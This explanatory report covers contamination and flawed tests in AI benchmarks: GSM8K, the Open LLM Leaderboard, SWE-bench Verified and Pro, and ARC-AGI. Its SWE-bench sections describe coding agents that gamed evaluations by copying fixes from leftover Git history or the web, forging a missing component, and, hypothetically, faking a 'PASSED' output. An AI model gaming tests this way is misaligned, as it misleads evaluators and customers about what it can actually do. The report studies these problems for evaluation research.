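*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured score inflation on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 basic arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The researchers, who worked at Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on a new set of similar problems called GSM1k.

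The researchers showed each writer three GSM8K problems and asked them to write a new one, without using a language model, that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after this check, a quality audit and a final selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers.

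The rebuilt ImageNet test had turned out harder than the original. Zhang and colleagues checked whether GSM1k was also harder than GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems. The new test was therefore about as hard as the old one, or slightly easier.

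| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

Yi-6B-Chat's score dropped the most, and the scores of the leading models of the time hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues also tested lesser-known models from near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Many did substantially worse on GSM1k, which the researchers took as evidence of gaming.

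The inflation was uneven enough to change the models' ranking. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained for mathematics, was 0.9 points ahead of Llama 3 70B on the public test and 5.2 points behind it on the new one. Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal when they repeated the tests with a different prompt. Some of the other drops depended more on the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3 with the second prompt.

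Memorized questions probably explain only part of the drop in scores. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose, and Math-Shepherd was one of the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some developers had also trained on similar problems or picked the model version that scored best.

The flat results for leading models don't prove that their training data was clean, because a model that can solve 93% of such problems unaided gains at most 7 points from seeing the answers. Zhang and colleagues thought strong reasoning was a more likely explanation than careful filtering, since Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. The results also cover only models from 2024 and earlier, on a test that soon became too easy to rank the best ones.

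### Six new tests

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests:

| Test | Task | Why Hugging Face chose it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge questions with ten options | Harder than MMLU, with fewer errors after expert review |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Very hard for non-experts, and closed to web-crawling bots |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries and other puzzles of about 1,000 words | Requires reasoning over a long text; few models beat chance |
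| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems from a set of competition mathematics | Separates strong models from weak ones |
| IFEval | Instructions such as including a certain keyword | Software can check compliance exactly |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks, from logic to detecting sarcasm | Scores had tracked human preferences well |

Cost also influenced the choice of tests. Fourrier told Latent Space that running all of MATH would have taken several hours even for a 7B model. The six tests together took about two hours for a 7B model and 20 hours for a 70B model, on machines that rent for about $100 an hour. At that price, Hugging Face was giving away about $200 of computing for each 7B model and $2,000 for each 70B model, although it used spare capacity.

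The new tests were less contaminated than the old ones but hardly better protected. Anyone with a free account could open GPQA after agreeing to its terms, and Fourrier expected it to leak into training data eventually. She was already planning a third version of the leaderboard.

### Setting chance performance to zero

The overhaul also changed how Hugging Face combined the scores. A model that guesses gets about 25% on a test with four options and 0% on one that requires a written answer, so a plain average mixes different scales. Hugging Face therefore rescaled each score before averaging:

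rescaled score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

If a model can answer some questions and picks at random on the rest, its rescaled score is, on average, the percentage it can answer. For example, a model that can answer 20 of 100 four-option questions will get about 20 of the other 80 right by chance. Its raw score will be about 40 and its rescaled score about 20.

Rescaling can change which of two models is ahead, as in this hypothetical case:

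| Model and scale | Written answers | Four options | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, raw | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Model B, raw | 20 | 49 | 34.5 |
| Model A, rescaled | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Model B, rescaled | 20 | 32 | 26 |

Model B's 9-point lead on the four-option test becomes a 12-point lead, because only 75 raw points separate guessing from a perfect score. Multiple-choice tests that are easier to guess effectively get more weight.

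The rescaled scores also make it easier to see when a model does little better than guessing. Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 4.9 on GPQA, which corresponds to about 29% correct. But rescaling doesn't address contamination, since memorized answers still count as correct.

### What the new ranking showed

Some models moved as many as 59 places. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct came first with 43.0 out of 100, ahead of Llama 3 70B Instruct with 36.7. Latent Space thought overfitting or contamination was the most likely reason for the large moves.

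That is plausible, but the overhaul changed too many things at once to tell. The new tests measured partly different abilities, and the old scoring had contained errors. For example, the old software had stopped reading GSM8K answers at the first colon, so several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero even though they did well on the harder MATH problems. The new leaderboard's first top ten contained only companies' models and no hobbyists' merges, but Hugging Face had chosen which models to test first. Merges later came back. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained that developers were entering merges in the top 50 as ordinary models.

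The new scoring also had faults. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* recounts that in February 2025 Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected correct MATH answers in unexpected formats. The average MATH score rose by 4.66 points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. For the previous eight months, some models' positions had depended heavily on how they formatted their answers.

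The overhaul clearly did provide headroom, with 57 points left above the best model. An earlier replacement suggests how quickly headroom can disappear. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, came out in April 2018, and models passed its human baseline in a little over a year. Its successor, SuperGLUE, started in 2019 with people nearly 20 points ahead of the best model. Google's T5 came within a point of the human score that October, and models passed that score in January 2021. Both benchmarks kept their test answers hidden, but that doesn't stop models from improving.

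### The closure

Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025, about nine months after the overhaul. In a post on March 14, burtenshaw, a Hugging Face employee, called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended leaderboards that other groups maintained. burtenshaw described this approach as more sustainable because many groups would share the work of evaluating models instead of leaving it to one company.

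Running the leaderboard had become a burden. Its jobs had the lowest priority on Hugging Face's research computers, and any other project could interrupt them. In *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, T145 asked about a backlog and the absence of DeepSeek V3, a model with 685 billion parameters. A maintainer replied that the computers were full. The leaderboard's type of test was also going out of date. Two months after the closure, Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief scientist, wanted the industry to move toward tests of agents and of specific uses.

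No single leaderboard replaced the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of those that burtenshaw listed, Chatbot Arena ranks models by votes, OpenVLM covers models that process images, RewardBench covers models that grade other models' answers, and GAIA tests agents. None would run a hobbyist's new text model through a general set of tests. One user replied that developers now had nothing to measure their own models against, and that Hugging Face should have changed the tests every few months instead. That would have been expensive, because old models must be retested each time to remain comparable with new ones. Retesting 1,000 small models would cost about $200,000 at rental prices.

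When the leaderboard closed, people choosing between well-known models lost relatively little, because other organizations test those models, but small developers lost more. Sayed and Schuldt (2025) warn in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that small labs may struggle to get fair recognition on leaderboards that don't accept public submissions, such as Stanford's HELM.

The old results are still available. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds those of the first version, and Hugging Face counts more than 11,000 evaluated models in all. The testing software is public, so a developer can run the same tests on a new model and compare it with the old ones. But the developer has to pay for the computing, and readers have to trust the developer's own score, which is the problem the leaderboard was meant to solve.

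## SWE-bench: repair, replacement and withdrawal of endorsement

By the time the Open LLM Leaderboard closed, model developers were already competing on tests of agents. One of the most popular was SWE-bench, in which a model must repair real bugs in open-source software. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released it in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. The answers were on the internet before the benchmark existed, because the projects' developers had published their fixes.

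### How a repaired bug becomes a test

Each task starts from a bug that developers have already fixed on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code. A user describes the problem in an "issue". A developer then submits a "pull request", a proposed change that contains the repair and new tests for it. The makers of SWE-bench turned such pairs into tasks:

1. They set the project's code back to its state just before the repair.
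2. They used the text of the issue as the model's instructions.
3. They picked out the tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, which show whether the bug is gone. They added tests that pass on both versions, which show whether a new repair has broken something else.

The model can read and edit the code but never sees the tests. It solves the task only if the edited code passes all of them.

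This method yields realistic tasks that software can score. However, the projects' developers wrote the tests to check their own repair, so a different repair can be correct and still fail. One task concerns an option called "copy" that scikit-learn, a machine learning library, ignored. To pass, a model must make the program display a warning in exactly the words the developers agreed on in a discussion the model can't read.

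### The Verified set

OpenAI used SWE-bench to judge how well its models could act on their own, as part of its framework for severe risks, so it didn't want unfair tasks to make the models look weaker than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task independently, and OpenAI discarded the task if even one of them found a severe problem. The developers flagged problems with the tests in 61.1% of the tasks and with the descriptions in 38.3%. About 540 tasks were left, and OpenAI used 500 of them for SWE-bench Verified.

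The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Verified has a larger share of tasks with quick fixes, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

OpenAI made Verified together with the SWE-bench team, which runs its leaderboard. Scale AI later built a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, on its own.

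| Set | Tasks | Maintainer | OpenAI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | SWE-bench team | Reviewed 1,699 tasks in 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | SWE-bench team | Organized the review; reported scores until February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public | Scale AI | Recommended it from February to July 2026 |

OpenAI can take away much of a benchmark's prestige by no longer reporting scores on it and urging others to do the same, but only the maintainers can change the tasks or close the leaderboard.

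### Later code in the test environment

Software projects commonly use Git, which records every version of their code. SWE-bench was supposed to give models a copy of this record that ended just before the developers' repair. In 2025 a researcher reported on GitHub that some test environments also contained later versions. A model could list them with one command, find the repair and copy it. In one run on the testing tool pytest, a model wrote that later versions had already fixed the bug and that it would apply the same fix.

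Members of the SWE-bench team called agents' access to later repository history an ordinary bug. They had written code to remove that history and believed it worked. They had also read many records of agents' runs without noticing the problem, and thought they had missed it because only recent models had begun to exploit it. They released new environments without the later history and began building a website where anyone could browse the runs.

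The team also maintained that the flaw had affected only a tiny fraction of runs. This was a guess, since the researcher who reported it had done only a quick search and had no automatic way of checking old runs.

The team left the earlier history in place. Developers often look through old versions to find when a bug appeared, so a test of realistic work should let models do the same.

The patch did not fix every related benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the software used to build its environments for SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks) removed later history only from Python projects. Some task descriptions contained the number of the pull request, which agents used to find the repair. SWE-bench Pro had the same flaw.

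### How far scores fall in stricter environments

An agent with internet access doesn't need the leftover history, because it can look up the repair on GitHub. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes a 2026 test of both routes by Cursor, which sells its own coding model, Composer. An AI auditor read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had looked up the repair on the web in 57% of them and searched the leftover history in 9%. Cursor then deleted the history, blocked all websites except those that supply software packages, and ran the models again.

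| Model | Benchmark | What the testers removed | Change in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | Pro | History and web | −20.7 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Pro | History and web | −14.1 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Pro | History and web | Less than 1 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Multilingual | History and web | −9.1 | Jain |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multilingual | History and web | −4.3 | Jain |
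| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multilingual | Later history | −8.0 | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |
| Kimi 2.6 | Multilingual | Later history | −5.0 | *Claw-SWE-Bench* |

The two results for Opus 4.7 show how much the drop depends on the setup. Its score fell more when testers removed only the later history than in Cursor's test, which also blocked most of the web. Jain notes that models tried to look up the answer more often when Cursor told them to keep working.

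Amazon researchers Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-bench Pro without internet access to isolate the effect of the leftover history. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, they estimate that it inflated scores by up to 6.9%. When they told models to consult the history before editing any file, one small Qwen model's score rose by 17%. Models that had exploited the flaw little could therefore do so easily once told about it.

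Copying was more common than the drop in scores suggests. According to Cursor's auditor, 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs on Pro relied on a fix that the model had found. Those runs accounted for about 55 points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor removed the sources, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar share from Scale AI's own tests, in which a leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks and still solved 237 of them, about two thirds, with GitHub blocked.

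The inflation was uneven enough to change the ranking. Of the 18 combinations of model and reasoning effort that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's Composer 2.5 ranked ninth with open access and last without it. Cursor had little to gain from publishing that result, though Jain also uses the study to argue for tests based on private code, such as Cursor's own benchmark.

### OpenAI's audit of Verified

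In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws:

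- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the original repair. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that load a function called "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that calls the function something else fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems, but the task described only one of them.
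- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

The three-person reviews of 2024 had passed all of these tasks.

The audit implies a rough limit on fair scores. Its 59.4% of 138 tasks comes to 82, or 16.4% of the whole set. If no model could pass any of those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was 2.7 points below that, a gap of about 14 tasks.

But the 84% ceiling isn't firm, because a flawed task may be very hard rather than impossible. A model can guess a function's name from the project's naming conventions, and o3 may have solved some of the 82 tasks in a few of its 64 attempts. Steel's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published results, includes later scores above the ceiling, with 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 88.6% for Opus 4.8. That last score means 443 solved tasks, but only 418 are outside the group OpenAI called flawed, so Opus 4.8 must have solved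 at least 25 within it.

Other reviewers found fewer bad tasks. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole set was flawed, which would put the highest achievable score at 90% to 95%. Their estimate differs from OpenAI's partly because OpenAI used more reviewers and examined more tasks, including some that models solved part of the time. People also disagree about how much a programmer should infer from a vague description.

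### Signs of memorized answers

OpenAI's second complaint was contamination. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a new setting called "edit_only" in the web framework Django. The task description didn't clearly ask for it, but GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added the setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI checked its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash by having GPT-5 prompt them about every task. GPT-5 was given the answers and had up to 15 turns to elicit details from each model. In the strongest cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or repairs. Claude reproduced a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini produced details of a task's description and repair from only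 its ID number.

This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material in training. It is much weaker evidence about their scores, since OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, and a model may be able to fix a bug it remembers without relying on that memory. Memory helps most on tasks with unfair tests, because it supplies names and settings that nobody could work out from the description.

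OpenAI concluded that rising scores on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting Verified scores, asked other developers to stop too, and recommended using SWE-bench Pro until better tests existed.

### What the projects' maintainers would accept

A patch can also pass fair tests and still be unusable. METR, a research nonprofit, asked four maintainers of projects used in Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as if they were ordinary contributions. The reviewers did not know who had written each patch. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

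METR mixed in with the AI patches some repairs by human developers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% acceptance, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower with the reviewers than with the automatic tests.

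Some rejected patches ignored the project's style or were needlessly long. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the bug. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review.

Little of this gap is clearly due to gaming. If developers were training models to pass tests at the expense of everything else, the gap should have grown over time. METR found some growth, about 10 points a year, but most of it disappeared when METR looked only at models that had set records.

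METR's reviewers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a valid repair. This may not conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI's engineers were judging whether the tests could reject a correct repair. Many of the 31 patches may have been wrong, in which case they should have failed even if the tests were unfair.

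### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI designed Pro to be harder and less contaminated. Reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes three groups of tasks. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licenses require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. Scale AI hoped these terms would discourage companies from training on them. Another 276 tasks come from private code that 18 startups supplied, and Scale AI keeps 858 more in reserve.

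When SWE-bench Pro came out, OpenAI's GPT-5 led the public set with 23.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 23.1%. Both scored lower on the private code, GPT-5 with 14.9% and Claude with 17.8%. Scale AI regards the private results as a more realistic measure, but the scores may also be lower because startups' code is harder to work with. With 276 private tasks, Claude's three-point lead could easily be chance.

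Within eight months the best public score reached 80.3%. Better models account for only part of this 57-point rise. Scale AI's leaderboard later listed GPT-5 itself at 41.8% with high reasoning effort, so different settings may account for about 18 points. Scale AI allows most models 250 steps per task, but it limited some runs to 50.

One day after OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026, an independent reviewer published an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks and urged people not to switch. The most common fault was lenient tests. One task asked for a way to register on a forum without an email address, but its tests always supplied one. In another task, the developers' "is not one of" check originally behaved like "is one of". They later corrected it, but Pro had copied the earlier tests, so a correct solution would fail. Another user, who had checked the whole set, reported that 15% to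 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and got no reply after raising this with the maintainers.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, came to a similar conclusion. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation.

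### How models pass broken tasks

The best model must have passed some of the flagged tasks. Its score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. If the agents' count of 200 broken tasks is used instead, the minimum is 56.

Lenient tests can't explain all 105 passes. They are the most innocent explanation, since a model can pass them with an incomplete repair and without cheating. But the engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, about 36 other passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions.

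A model can pass a strict test by guessing what the developers did, since programmers tend to choose predictable names and the surrounding code contains clues. It may also remember the repair from training, or find it in the project's history or on the web. Another possibility is that the engineers were too harsh on some tasks. The total score does not distinguish between these explanations. Guessing a project's conventions is a useful skill, but a customer cannot learn from a copied repair how the model would handle a new bug.

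Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, measured the effect of lenient tests more directly. They had an AI agent read each successful patch, look for requirements it had missed, and write a new test for each suspected fault. A test counted only if the developers' own repair passed it, the patch failed it, and a second agent agreed that the task had asked for the behavior. They applied this to two attempts per task by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model:

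| Benchmark | Passing attempts that failed a new test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |

The lower scores are only partial corrections. Yao and colleagues checked only the passes, so a correct patch that an unfair test had rejected still counted as a failure. AI agents also made the final judgments about what each task required. But the large difference between the two benchmarks suggests that the recommended replacement had a worse problem with lenient tests than the benchmark it replaced.

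### Scale AI's repair

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a second version of Pro, made with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, together about two thirds of the set. More than half of the repairs were to the grading software or the test environment.

They used strong models to find faults in the tasks. One agent compared each task's instructions with its tests. Four combinations of model and agent software then attempted every task, and an AI judge examined each failure to decide whether the model or the task was at fault. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flagged faults. When the instructions omitted something that the tests required, the engineers added it. When the fault was in the tests, they usually dropped the task, because changing a test to fit the instructions would also change what it measured. A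 second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve each corrected task using only the new text.

Scale AI also blocked the ways agents could copy answers. Agents can now reach only the server that runs their model, and the grader applies their changes to a fresh copy of the project. When some agents could not download a software component, they forged one outside the project's own files, so their attempts passed in their own environment but failed on the fresh copy. Under the old setup, an agent could have replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" and earned full marks without repairing anything.

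After the repair, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, failing four. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference too small to separate the two models. Much of the room for improvement on the old version had consisted of unfair tasks. In one group of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, every system had failed the same 18 before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those.

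Dan and colleagues argue that the new version is still useful for cheaper models, the weakest of which scored 87.2%. They also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. But they included a task only if at least two of five model families had failed it, which biases the selection against those families, as with Humanity's Last Exam.

A model can score near-perfectly even if some of its repairs are incomplete. Yao and colleagues found 219 faulty passes on the old version, with at most two per task, so at least 110 tasks had tests that were too lenient. Scale AI dropped 89 tasks for all reasons and strengthened the tests of one. By Yao and colleagues' standard, at least 20 lenient tasks probably remain, unless the new instructions no longer ask for what the faulty patches left out. Dan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking network access doesn't stop a model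 from reproducing a public repair it has memorized.

### OpenAI as competitor and auditor

OpenAI sells models that compete on the benchmarks it audits, so it could drop a benchmark it is losing by declaring it broken. When it withdrew its support for Verified, a rival's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the record. OpenAI's choice of tasks also favored its own interests. It audited the tasks o3 often failed, which is a good way to find tests that wrongly reject its models' solutions but a poor way to find tests that wrongly accept them.

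The evidence of unfair tests is convincing because OpenAI named tasks and printed their tests. Anyone can see, for example, that the pylint task depends on a name its description doesn't give. For SWE-bench Pro, the maintainer's later review confirmed that the problems were widespread. OpenAI reported contamination in its own model first, but outsiders have less evidence of contamination than of unfair tests, since they have only selected transcripts and no totals.

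OpenAI was less careful about what it recommended. It had tested Pro for contamination before endorsing it, and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified. But it published its full audit of the tasks only five months later, although the independent reviewer had found serious faults in a sample of 100. Other organizations relied on Pro in the meantime. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety used it to track progress on its public dashboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped Pro before OpenAI did, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

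### What developers report now

Verified and Pro both stayed in use after losing an endorsement. Anthropic published Verified scores for Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Opus 4.8 in May, after OpenAI had asked developers to stop reporting them. The SWE-bench team still lists Verified on its website, where it thanks OpenAI and Anthropic for their support. Epoch AI runs its own version of Verified, with 484 tasks that it has checked on its own machines. Dan and colleagues write that developers still widely report Pro scores when they release models.

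Developers have also started to report scores on DeepSWE, a newer set of 113 tasks. Gupta and colleagues compared their own DeepSWE results with published scores for 17 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Engineers wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch, so models can't look up the solutions in old pull requests. They also wrote new tests to avoid the weaknesses of borrowed ones. But when Yao and colleagues examined 2,848 passing attempts on DeepSWE, 43.5% failed an additional test, a higher share than on either Verified or Pro. Counting those attempts as failures lowered the overall success rate from 45.7% to 25.8%.

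## ARC-AGI and FrontierMath: private questions and who holds them

Models can look up or remember answers to SWE-bench because its tasks come from public code. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, use new questions that their maintainers keep off the internet. But maintainers have to send the questions to a commercial model to score it, and a company that pays for a benchmark may also want to see them.

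### The puzzles

AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems that nobody prepared it for. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, most often three. One unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling in each enclosed shape. The test taker has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

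Every ARC-AGI puzzle has a different rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles require no language or facts, only ideas such as counting and recognizing objects, which children typically acquire before age four. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training.

### Three levels of secrecy

ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that maintains the benchmark, divides the puzzles by who may see them:

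| Set | Who sees the puzzles | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Practice and training |
| Semi-private | Companies whose models ARC Prize tests | Scores of commercial models |
| Private | A few trusted parties | Final scores in a yearly contest |

ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets, one semi-private and one private, with 120 puzzles each. The contest runs on Kaggle without internet access. In 2025, the semi-private set determined the standings during the contest and the private set determined the prizes, much like Kaggle's usual split. Contestants had to share their solutions before seeing their final scores.

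The semi-private set dates from 2024. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* compared five systems on public and semi-private puzzles. Icecuber, the 2020 contest winner, fell from 39% on the public puzzles to 17% on the semi-private ones, and Claude 3.5 fell from 21% to 14%. Ryan Greenblatt's system scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones. The order of the five didn't change, but icecuber's lead over Claude shrank from 18 points to 3. The public puzzles in that version were easier, which may account for part of these drops.

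### Limits on cost and checks on claims

A program can often solve more puzzles by trying more candidate answers, so a score means little without its cost. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the first version of the benchmark at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at $20,000. The o3 versions OpenAI later released scored lower, for instance 53% at medium effort.

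Contestants can use only a fixed amount of computing. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes fitting a 176-billion-parameter model onto four graphics processors, with a twelve-hour limit for ARC-AGI-2. In 2025 the winning program cost about $0.20 per puzzle.

ARC Prize's policy caps each run of a commercial model at $10,000, but the organization has not kept to it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, lists 12 runs from September 2026 that cost from over $17,000 to nearly $50,000 each.

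ARC Prize runs these tests itself. It may also verify an outsider's claim if all the code is public. Its staff inspect the code and run it on the semi-private puzzles. They accept the result if it is close enough to the public score, which for ARC-AGI-2 means within 3 percentage points.

ARC Prize normally accepts a commercial model on its verified leaderboard only if the provider earns more than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a company with many customers needs a model that does well at more than one test. That argument has limits, because large companies also gain a lot from a record score. Smaller developers can use a separate leaderboard, where ARC Prize doesn't verify scores by default.

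### Three versions in seven years

Each new version responded to what models had learned to do. ARC Prize's *Results* gives these top scores as of November 20, 2026, all of which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached or shared:

| Version | Released | What changed | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | More complex puzzles of more even difficulty | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games instead of grid puzzles | 100% |

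ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple turn-based games without giving it the rules or the goal. The model has to work out both by trial and error, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set the human baseline.

ARC-AGI-3 initially left models plenty of room to improve. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 later raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%. ARC-AGI-3 also separated models that scored close together on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 5 was about two points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-2 but scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3.

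Some of that difference came from the software that connected the models to the games. In July 2026, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official setup discarded the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's own setup kept that reasoning and condensed long conversations. By September, ARC Prize was reporting two kinds of score. Its "standard" setup gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward written notes. Its "provider adapter" uses the memory features each company designed for its own model. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

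Which model ranks first depends on the setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and the results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, apparently also with an adapter. The adapter is closer to what customers use, while the standard setup makes it easier to compare the models themselves. Publishing both scores was a reasonable answer to OpenAI's complaint, although a company can now quote whichever it prefers.

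ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### How a model can overfit to puzzles it has never seen

While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older grid puzzles, ARC Prize noticed "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in the model's reasoning. ARC-AGI uses those colors for those numbers, but the test software had sent only grids of numbers, without naming the benchmark or any colors. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They couldn't tell whether Google had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised the score.

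The color code is public, so this is not evidence that hidden puzzles leaked. Chollet and colleagues worried instead that a model can overfit to a private set if the public puzzles resemble it closely enough.

Suppose the designers build every puzzle from two of 40 basic ideas, such as reflecting a shape or continuing a pattern. There are 780 possible pairs. If they publish 400 random puzzles, each idea will appear in about 20 of them, but about 60% of the private puzzles will use a pair that no public puzzle uses. Training on the public puzzles still covers all 40 ideas, so a model only has to find the right two for each private puzzle. That is much easier than working out an unfamiliar rule, which is what the benchmark is supposed to test.

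Developers can go well beyond the published examples. The team that won the 2025 contest made heavy use of synthetic data.

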